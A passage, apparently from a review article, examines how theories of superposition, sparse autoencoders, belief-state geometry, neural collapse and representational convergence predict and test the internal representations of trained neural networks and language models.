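The researchers noticed the clusters before they recognized the shapes, so they explained the clusters after the fact rather than predicting them. The shapes also depend on the data. If one feature in a pentagon becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement becomes two opposite pairs that leave out the rare feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. They suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

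### What happens as networks get wider?

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Every feature was equally frequent and equally important, yet narrow networks split them into two groups, representing some at close to full strength and others hardly at all. As the researchers increased the width, the represented group grew steadily until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows as

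m* ∼ E ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For these networks, the right side is 265, which has to be multiplied by a constant of order 1. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, but the interference from representing it shrinks as the width grows. Below the critical width the loss hardly falls with width, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

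Their theory treats the overlaps as random noise and doesn't use polygons. It correctly predicts how many features a narrow network will drop, but it can't predict which ones when the features are all alike.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, had already used the 1/m rule to explain why wider language models have lower loss. The rule comes from geometry. If n directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least

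(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 50,000 directions, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000, so doubling the width roughly halves the minimum interference. In toy models that dropped most features, the loss fell with width at a rate that depended on how common the dropped features were. In toy models that represented every feature, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

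Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for another family, Chinchilla.

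These exponents count against the idea that language models simply drop rare tokens, because the loss would then fall very slowly with width, given how often different tokens occur. The exponents are weaker evidence that training has found a good arrangement, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite a rival explanation, in which loss falls as 1/m because many parameters serve the same function and their errors average out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

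### When features occur together

The polygons arise when features are independent, but words in real text are not independent of one another. Elhage and colleagues had tested small groups of correlated features. Their networks placed features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was less, and merged them if there was even less. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

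In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as prepositions. They used the same network as Elhage and colleagues. Each of the 1.6 million training inputs recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs.

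They found that overlap can help. Suppose three words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√3. Each word that is present adds 1/3 to all three outputs, so when all three are present, every output is 1, the correct value. These overlaps are positive, and would cause errors if the words appeared independently. The arrangement also needs smaller weights, with squares that sum to 1 instead of 3, so training with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, favours it.

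In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81 per cent of the passages containing it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" low.

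A network can use both strategies. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. The balance also shifts with width, the number of dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they did not overlap. Predicting the geometry therefore requires knowing the width, the correlations, and whether training used weight decay.

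Networks trained on modular addition form circles even when no two numbers occur together more often than others, so correlation isn't the only source of circles. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the task, which requires the sine and cosine of an angle. When they kept only the directions for these quantities in one such network, less than a tenth of the total, accuracy was still 94 per cent. Removing those directions reduced it to 3 per cent.

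Which features overlap depends on both chance and correlations in the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks had to fit 30 classes into ten dimensions. The researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds on each kind of data, then checked whether the same pairs of classes overlapped by similar amounts in different networks. The correlation between networks was 0.17 when the inputs were independent, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when correlations extended across all of them. So for independent features, the theory can at best predict the shape of the arrangement, and which feature goes where is largely a matter of chance. Strong correlations throughout the data make the arrangement much more predictable.

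### Recovering the features

In a language model, researchers start with the activations and don't know the features. Sparse autoencoders, their main tool for finding them, run the toy model in reverse. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z:

z = ReLU(Uh + c), with U, c and D chosen to minimize |h − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

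The columns of D are the proposed feature directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty on activity. Olshausen and Field used essentially the same objective for patches of natural images. Their program searched for the best activities for each patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder calculates its activities in one step, which makes it practical for very large numbers of activations. Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers had applied sparse coding to word embeddings. In a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues, people tried to pick the odd word out of lists drawn from the embeddings' dimensions. They were right 57 per cent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 per cent with the sparse ones.

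Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, set out when this kind of recovery should work. Their argument has three steps. Networks trained to classify things learn the underlying features up to a linear mixing, sparse coding can undo the mixing, and tests with people can check whether the results make sense. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), gives the condition for the second step, which comes from a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing. If at most K of N features are active at once, the number of dimensions must exceed a constant times

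K ln(N/K)

With a million features, of which 50 are active, this is about 500 dimensions. With 1,000 active, it is about 6,900, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The formula has the same form as the critical width that Guo and colleagues found, so the width at which it becomes worthwhile to represent every feature is roughly the width at which they can all be read back.

This guarantee does not yet cover sparse autoencoders trained on language models. The proof of the first step assumes that training has reached the best possible solution and that there are as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition. The condition for the second step assumes that the researcher already knows the feature directions, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that the autoencoder's one-step calculation is also too simple to achieve the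 best possible recovery. In a related result, Shi and colleagues show that purely linear readouts need a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

### Features shaped by the tool

A sparse autoencoder always produces a list of directions, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders but kept their directions close to the random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so high scores on those evaluations are poor evidence that the network uses the directions.

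Networks can represent a concept as a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week. This circle lies close to a plane, so a sparse autoencoder could represent it with a few directions whose activities all change around the circle. It could also give each stretch of the circle its own direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained at least 85 per cent of the variance. All five types divided each curve among many partly redundant features, far more than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. For the years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

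The types of sparse autoencoder also divided the same space differently. Around the weekdays, those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features separated regions by angle, while those that penalize total activity separated them with straight boundaries. Since the activations were the same, these differences must come from the autoencoders.

The result also depends on the chosen sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and varied how many features the sparse autoencoder could use at once. It captured the shapes most compactly when it could use about four. With fewer, it split each shape among unrelated groups of features, and with many more, it spread each shape over redundant features. In a language model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

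Bhalla and colleagues reassembled some of the pieces by grouping features according to which ones tended to be active together and which excluded one another, allowing for how often each was active. The groups included known curves for temperature and colour, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as earlier researchers had done, did not separate the known curves. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, since many features respond to a mixture of things.

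They also suggest that curved representations could explain two common complaints about sparse autoencoders: that different training runs find different features, and that changing a single feature often has unreliable effects. This is plausible, but both problems would also appear if the features were artifacts of the autoencoder. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could test whether moving an activation along a reassembled curve changes the model's behaviour more predictably than changing single features does.

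To predict the code in a particular language model, a theorist needs to know the model's features, how often each occurs and which occur together. If these come from a sparse autoencoder, the prediction already assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, so a match would only weakly support the theory. Prieto and colleagues avoided this problem by using words, which anyone can count, but words are only part of what a language model represents.

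## Do prediction-trained networks hold the beliefs of an ideal predictor?

Without a list of features, a theorist can still predict what a network represents by starting from the process that generated its training data. If that process has hidden states, the theorist can calculate what an ideal predictor would track, then look for the same thing inside a network trained to predict the next token.

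### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process whose states an observer can't see. At each step it emits a visible token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that produces sequences of the form 01R01R…, where R is a random 0 or 1. The process cycles in a fixed order through three states, here called Zero, One and Random after the token that each emits.

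Someone who joins partway through doesn't know the state but can give each state a probability. This set of probabilities is the belief state, and "belief" means nothing more than that here. After each token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / (the same sum, added up over every j)

Here bᵢ is the old probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

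Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees a 1. Zero can't have emitted it. One always emits 1 and moves to Random, so it contributes 1/3 to Random. Random emits 1 half the time and moves to Zero, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to Zero. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. If the next token is 0, Random contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to Zero, and Zero contributes 1/3 to One. These contributions are equal, so the new belief is split evenly between Zero and One.

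| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The belief contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else. It can also contain more than the next-token probabilities. Three of the beliefs in the table give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it.

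A recurrent network carries forward only its current activity, so it has to retain all of this information to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at every earlier token and could in principle work out each prediction afresh. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much less obvious for transformers. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts one of their processes perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A trained transformer could therefore have predicted well and still contradicted the theory.

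### A fractal in the activations

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then produces a token that matches the resulting state 85 per cent of the time. Because the tokens are unreliable, an observer is never certain of the state, and different token histories lead to different beliefs. When these beliefs are plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, they form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. The fractal can be calculated from the process without examining any network.

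The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on Mess3 sequences. They then fitted a linear probe for each state's probability, which together map activations a to beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal.

The regression had nearly 200 adjustable numbers and might have created the resemblance itself, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to a fifth of the data still produced the fractal in the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training. *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared trained and randomly initialized networks on other processes, and the random networks did not produce the predicted geometry.

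None of these controls shows that the network tracks more than the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of the state that favours A), and the same holds for the other tokens and their states. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal at a smaller scale, and the network needs them to predict the next token well, even if it tracks nothing else.

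A second process provides a better test because many of the 36 beliefs an observer can reach give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction. Training can reward this in a transformer because later positions read from earlier ones. However, the belief geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, and the theory does not specify where it should appear.

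### What attention can compute

Bayes' rule works step by step, building each belief from the one before. An attention head handles all positions in parallel and adds up a contribution from each earlier token. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what beliefs a network could form under this constraint. Their formula treats each token s as if it were the only one seen, and adds the resulting corrections to the starting belief π:

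constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(state now | token s) − π]

If Mess3 moves to each of the other states with probability x, a token's influence on this belief is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15, it falls to 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. In a trained one-layer transformer, the attention weights fell at this rate, almost regardless of which tokens appeared. The activations just after attention formed the fractal the formula gives, which looks quite different from the fractal of ideal beliefs. The feed-forward block then transformed the first fractal into the second, in a way the theory doesn't yet explain.

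The researchers had used the observed decay to guide their theory, so the theory's other consequences are a better test of it. When x is above 1/3, the multiplier is negative. At x = 0.5, the process changes state at every step, so evidence that it was in state A one step ago is evidence against A now. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot reproduce this alternation. Networks with one head did predict worse, and networks with two used them for the positive and negative contributions.

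This theory therefore predicts part of a mechanism, by treating the architecture as a constraint on the best solution. It fits best when the token matches the state between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. The fit gradually worsens outside that range, which includes the 85 per cent used in the 2024 experiment.

### Many hidden variables

Natural data presumably reflect many hidden variables, so the full belief has very many dimensions. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief over them has 242 dimensions. But if the variables remain independent of one another given the tokens, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes of this size running in parallel. They merged the five outputs into one token from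 a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the processes as separate.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. In theory, separate beliefs would occupy 10 dimensions and the joint belief 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough to hold the joint belief, gave similar results.

The output stage may partly explain this. A transformer exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities, which is the right way to combine the probabilities of independent events. In these processes, each separate belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of that process's next output. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges its predictions, but not that it holds beliefs that go beyond them.

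The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. This made the ideal beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so keeping them separate would lose information. The networks' representations still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when a fifth of the tokens were replaced, and slowly gained dimensions when there was more noise. An ideal predictor would not have used a representation that loses information, so any explanation of why the networks did has to include the learning rule.

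### From decoding to use

The 2024 study acknowledges that it did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, so the geometry could be a by-product. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) addresses this problem using the same trained Mess3 network, where the correct output for any inserted belief can be calculated exactly. It concludes that unregularized probes, which have no penalty on large weights, favour features that fail under intervention. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly requires hidden states read from a network's activations to predict transitions in new data, and changes to those states to have the expected effect on the output.

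Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, ran such an intervention on small transformers trained on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs. They took the belief about one process from a different sequence and wrote it into the activations, leaving the belief about the other process unchanged. They compared the network's prediction with the one an ideal predictor would make from the altered pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between having no effect and matching the ideal prediction, and partial edits gave intermediate predictions. This is good evidence that the network used the beliefs, although such edits did not work well for some of the processes they tried.

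They also changed what the network could observe. In one set of processes, the ideal beliefs need 8 dimensions when both outputs are visible. Hiding one output makes the beliefs depend on one another and raises the number to about 22. To account for 95 per cent of the variance, trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average with both outputs visible and 27 with one hidden. Both figures are well above the ideal, but the number rose in all ten comparisons, as the theory predicted.

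### Language models reading artificial sequences

A language model can also learn a hidden process from a prompt, without changes to its weights. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models could predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models with nearly the best possible accuracy.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*) looked for an ideal predictor's beliefs inside six open models. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores overstate how much the models track, because for most processes the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences of independent letters.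 But they usually scored higher on the real sequences, by a margin that varied between processes roughly as the theory predicts. For two families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities did.

The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from another sequence. In the later layers, this shifted the model's prediction to the one the inserted belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But changing a belief usually also changes the next-token probabilities, which alone could have caused the shift. Balcells and colleagues therefore also moved the belief in directions that leave those probabilities the same. The change carried through to later layers, but they could not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token. In the 01R example, swapping the beliefs that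 follow "10" and "01" and checking the prediction two tokens ahead would settle this.

Models may not rely on beliefs for every process. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares how well beliefs can be decoded with how much they control the output, and distinguishes settings dominated by beliefs from settings dominated by observations.

The beliefs can also lie along a bent path instead of in a flat triangle. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from bell curves with different averages. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve it was given, and its activations for the different averages lay along such a path. Moving an activation along the path shifted the average of the predicted numbers and mostly preserved their spread, while moving it in a straight line made the spread too wide.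 Here too, the belief is hard to separate from the prediction.

### Natural text

In all these experiments, researchers knew the process because they had specified it. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so nobody can calculate an ideal predictor's beliefs about it. Retinal theorists are unsure which scenes count as natural, but they can at least photograph some.

One reply is that any set of token sequences can be described as the output of a hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states. Shai and colleagues add that a belief can be defined by the futures it predicts, whichever hidden process a theorist chooses. This shows that ideal beliefs about English exist in principle, but because such a model can be fitted to any data set, the fact that one fits English rules nothing out. The beliefs would also need far more dimensions than a network has, so the network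 would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet specify what it should discard. In their 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues suggest that the need to compress should lead large models to keep separate beliefs about separate variables, each in a small subspace. This is plausible, but their evidence comes only from small networks and artificial data.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such subspaces in Gemma-2-9B without assuming a particular data-generating process. He grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Five of 13 candidates passed a test that required position within the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed according to the reported p-values, but one did according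 to a caption in the paper.

Interventions gave weaker results. Levinson pushed the activations towards different corners and had another model judge whether the text changed accordingly. Most candidates scored no better than the random groups. The best scored 0.42, against 0.36 for the highest random group, and seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But the judge could not reliably recognize the second-person corner even in unaltered text. These shapes can't be confirmed as beliefs because there are no known hidden states to compare them with. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader proposal that language models hold beliefs over a low-dimensional space of concepts and move through it as they read.

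Another way to avoid the objection is to plant a known variable in realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary documents while he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. He arranged the directions in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. Because he knew how the active direction changed and what probabilities Gemma gave each token, he could calculate what an ideal predictor would believe about which direction was active.

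A linear probe recovered these beliefs from the new model with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore reflects recognizing the current direction from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model has learned how the directions follow one another. The eight directions' average activations also formed a ring, and the correct order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Word-pair statistics could explain the ring too, since words favoured by neighbouring directions tend to occur near each other. Jerpelea made no interventions, so the results don't show whether the model uses the recovered beliefs or the ring.

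The planted variable is still artificial. Jerpelea proposes studying a real variable next, perhaps one from syntax. The proposal is to estimate from a training corpus how the variable changes through a text, then predict the variable's geometry in a language model such as OLMo.

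## Can network theories be tested as the neural theories were?

OLMo, the language model that Jerpelea proposes to study, comes with its training text. Retinal theorists have no comparable record of everything a mouse has seen, let alone what its ancestors saw. Researchers also know more about the other ingredients of a normative theory for a network than for a brain.

| Ingredient | In a brain | In a trained network |
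|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Estimated, for example from photographs | A stored data set, though companies often keep it private |
| Encoding model | A simplified guess at how the neurons respond | The architecture, known exactly |
| Constraints | Noise, energy and cell numbers, each hard to measure | Numbers of units and weights, and any penalty on large weights |
| Objective | A conjecture | The training loss, written down by the builders |

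The learning rule is known too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that researchers can record every weight, activation and slope of the loss throughout training. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than lack of access. For example, anyone with the training text can read any document in it, but no simple formula describes its overall statistics.

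### Training again with one thing changed

Researchers can test a theory of a network by retraining the network with different data, a different loss or a different width, and checking whether the representation changes as the theory predicts. Retraining with a new random seed shows how much of the result is due to chance. Biologists can't run the equivalent experiment, such as repeating the evolution of the mouse in dimmer light.

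Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran such a test with eight pairs of artificial languages. The two languages in a pair had the same token frequencies and were equally hard to predict, but had different rules for which tokens follow which. Picozzi trained three kinds of network on each language and measured the distances between each network's next-token probabilities in different contexts. Changing the language changed these distances almost exactly as predicted, while changing the architecture hardly affected them. The result is clean partly because the distances come from the outputs, which must be similar in any two networks that predict the same language well, whereas their internal representations are freer to differ.

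Such experiments are practical only for small models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which take under an hour on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. A model that uses 500 billion weights on each of 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or almost half a year on 10,000 such chips. A university group can train the small model a hundred times with different seeds, but no company will do that with the large one.

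The company that built a frontier model can still record its activations and intervene on them, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It can also examine copies saved during training, or train the finished model further on altered data. Further training is a weaker test than training from scratch, because the model starts from the solution it has already learned. The best affordable test is probably to derive a prediction from many small models and check it on the large one.

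### What the loss leaves open

A training loss is more like reproductive success than like the information sent by a fly's eye. Biologists agree that selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but this doesn't tell them what a particular cell is for. Similarly, the next-token loss applies to a language model as a whole. Researchers intervened on Llama's activations to discover that 28 of its units add numbers, and could not have inferred this from the loss. A theorist who wants to derive a single component has to propose a narrower objective for it, and that proposal is as speculative as it would be in neuroscience. Many chatbots are also trained in several stages with different objectives, so more than one objective may have shaped a component.

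Training may also stop short of the best solution. Nobody can calculate how far a language model is from its optimum, because nobody knows the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on English. In small networks with a known optimum, training sometimes misses it. For example, some of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained got stuck in the worse of two arrangements.

Networks that have reached the lowest possible loss may still have many different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the complete set of solutions for a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU. The network's output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ contains the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden activity but leaves every output the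 same.

Suppose a network has to learn that canaries fly and are yellow, and that robins fly and have a red breast. It has one input for each bird, two hidden units, and an output for each of the three properties. All the networks below produce the correct outputs. The cosine is 1 if the activities for the two birds point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Network | Hidden activity for canary | Hidden activity for robin | Cosine | Sum of squared weights |
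|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 204 |
| C | (1.16, 0.16) | (0.16, 1.16) | 0.27 | 5.5 |

A researcher recording from network A would conclude that it treats the birds as unrelated, while one recording from B would conclude that it barely distinguishes them. Network C has the smallest possible weights. Any other network with weights that small has the same pattern of activity, apart from a rotation or reflection, so its cosine is also 0.27.

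With more items, the freedom is almost unlimited. Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the hidden activities for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also trained a ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

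Robustness to noise in the weights could push a network towards a solution like C. Such noise adds an average error that grows with the squares of the hidden activities and of the output weights, so it would add far more error in network B than in network C. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not favour C, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to weight noise may matter for brains as well, since the strengths of real synapses fluctuate. In artificial networks, weight decay also favours solutions with small weights.

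### Neural collapse

Classifiers are a well-known case where a limit on the weights helps determine the geometry. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which happens when researchers keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right. The classifier's last hidden layer comes to respond almost identically to all examples of a class, and the average responses for the different classes spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

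To explain it, theorists ignore the earlier layers and treat the last layer's activities as numbers that training can set freely. They limit the total size of these activities, and likewise of the output weights, as a stand-in for weight decay. Without these limits there would be no best solution, because a network that already favours the right class can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores. Suppose there are three classes and the right class scores 3, the most the limits allow. If the directions for the classes are at right angles, the wrong classes each score 0 and the right one gets a probability of 0.91. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, the wrong classes each score −1.5 and the probability rises to 0.98.

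Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, extended this argument to next-token prediction. They proved that if the probabilities of a set of next tokens have a symmetry, the best last-layer activities and output weights share it. If colours are interchangeable as answers to a question about someone's favourite colour, the output weights for any two colours should be at the same angle to each other. For a question about when a project will finish, the similarity between the output weights for two weekdays should depend only on how many days apart they are. They found patterns of this kind in open models, including Mistral-7B.

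This evidence is weaker than the proof. Du and colleagues designed the prompts to have the required symmetry, and their prediction would hold equally well if every pair of the seven weekdays were separated by the same angle, instead of the weekdays forming a circle. Their theory also assumes that the rest of the network can produce whatever activities the last layer needs, so it does not explain how the earlier layers represent anything.

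### The optimum and the learning path

A theorist can derive a representation by calculating the best solution, or by following the weights through training to see where they end up. The difference is visible in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose weights w₁ and w₂ must multiply to 2. If e = 2 − w₁w₂ is the error, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

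dw₁/dt = e · w₂ and dw₂/dt = e · w₁

These rates imply that w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training. A network that starts with both weights at 0.1 ends with both at 1.41, while one that starts at 2 and 0 ends at 2.20 and 0.91. Both have zero loss, but the hidden unit responds 55 per cent more strongly in the second. Calculating the optimum shows only that the product of the weights is 2. Predicting the separate weights requires the starting point and the learning rule as well. Weight decay would gradually erase the difference, so the two derivations would eventually agree.

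Following the path of training also yields predictions about networks that have not finished training. In the bird example, if the weights start out very small, those that encode what the two birds have in common at first grow about 1.7 times as fast as those that encode the difference. For a while, the network therefore represents canaries and robins as almost the same, although it does not do so at any optimum. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory of deep learning to be mainly a "mechanics" of this kind, which predicts average quantities over the course of training. Such a theory would be easier to test than a theory of how a nervous system reached its present design, because researchers can save copies of a network throughout training but have no comparable record of evolution.

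### Do different networks end up alike?

If networks with different starting points and architectures arrived at the same representation, the learning path would matter less. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between networks rose with capability.

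Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why similarity scores can rise even if representations don't converge. With a fixed number of samples, many similarity measures give unrelated representations a higher score when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

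Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how similar all pairs of samples are in one network with how similar they are in the other. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of a sample's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

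*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since one measure is local and ignores exact distances while the other is global and depends on them. The paper therefore compares minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the samples with the smallest total length. Agreement on these links also rose with capability, but the trend flattened when the lengths had to match as well. The paper calls the tree a global structure, but at least half of its links join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is partly local too.

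Language models agree more in their outputs than in their internal activity. Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts by how far apart ten language models placed them. The average correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between next-token probabilities and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. This fits the analysis of equal-loss solutions, in which training determines a network's outputs but leaves some freedom in how the network produces them. A theory that predicts the order of the months around a circle should therefore hold for more models than one that predicts exact distances. Most of the models share much of their data as well as their loss and learning rule, so their agreement alone does not show which of these factors causes it. Testing that requires retraining models with one factor changed.

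### The information bottleneck

One theory avoids the problem of geometry by measuring only how much information a layer carries, which no invertible change to its activity can alter. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, proposed by Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky in 2015, a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards everything else about the input. If X is the input, Y the label and T the layer's activity, the layer should minimize

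I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another, and β sets the value of predicting the label.

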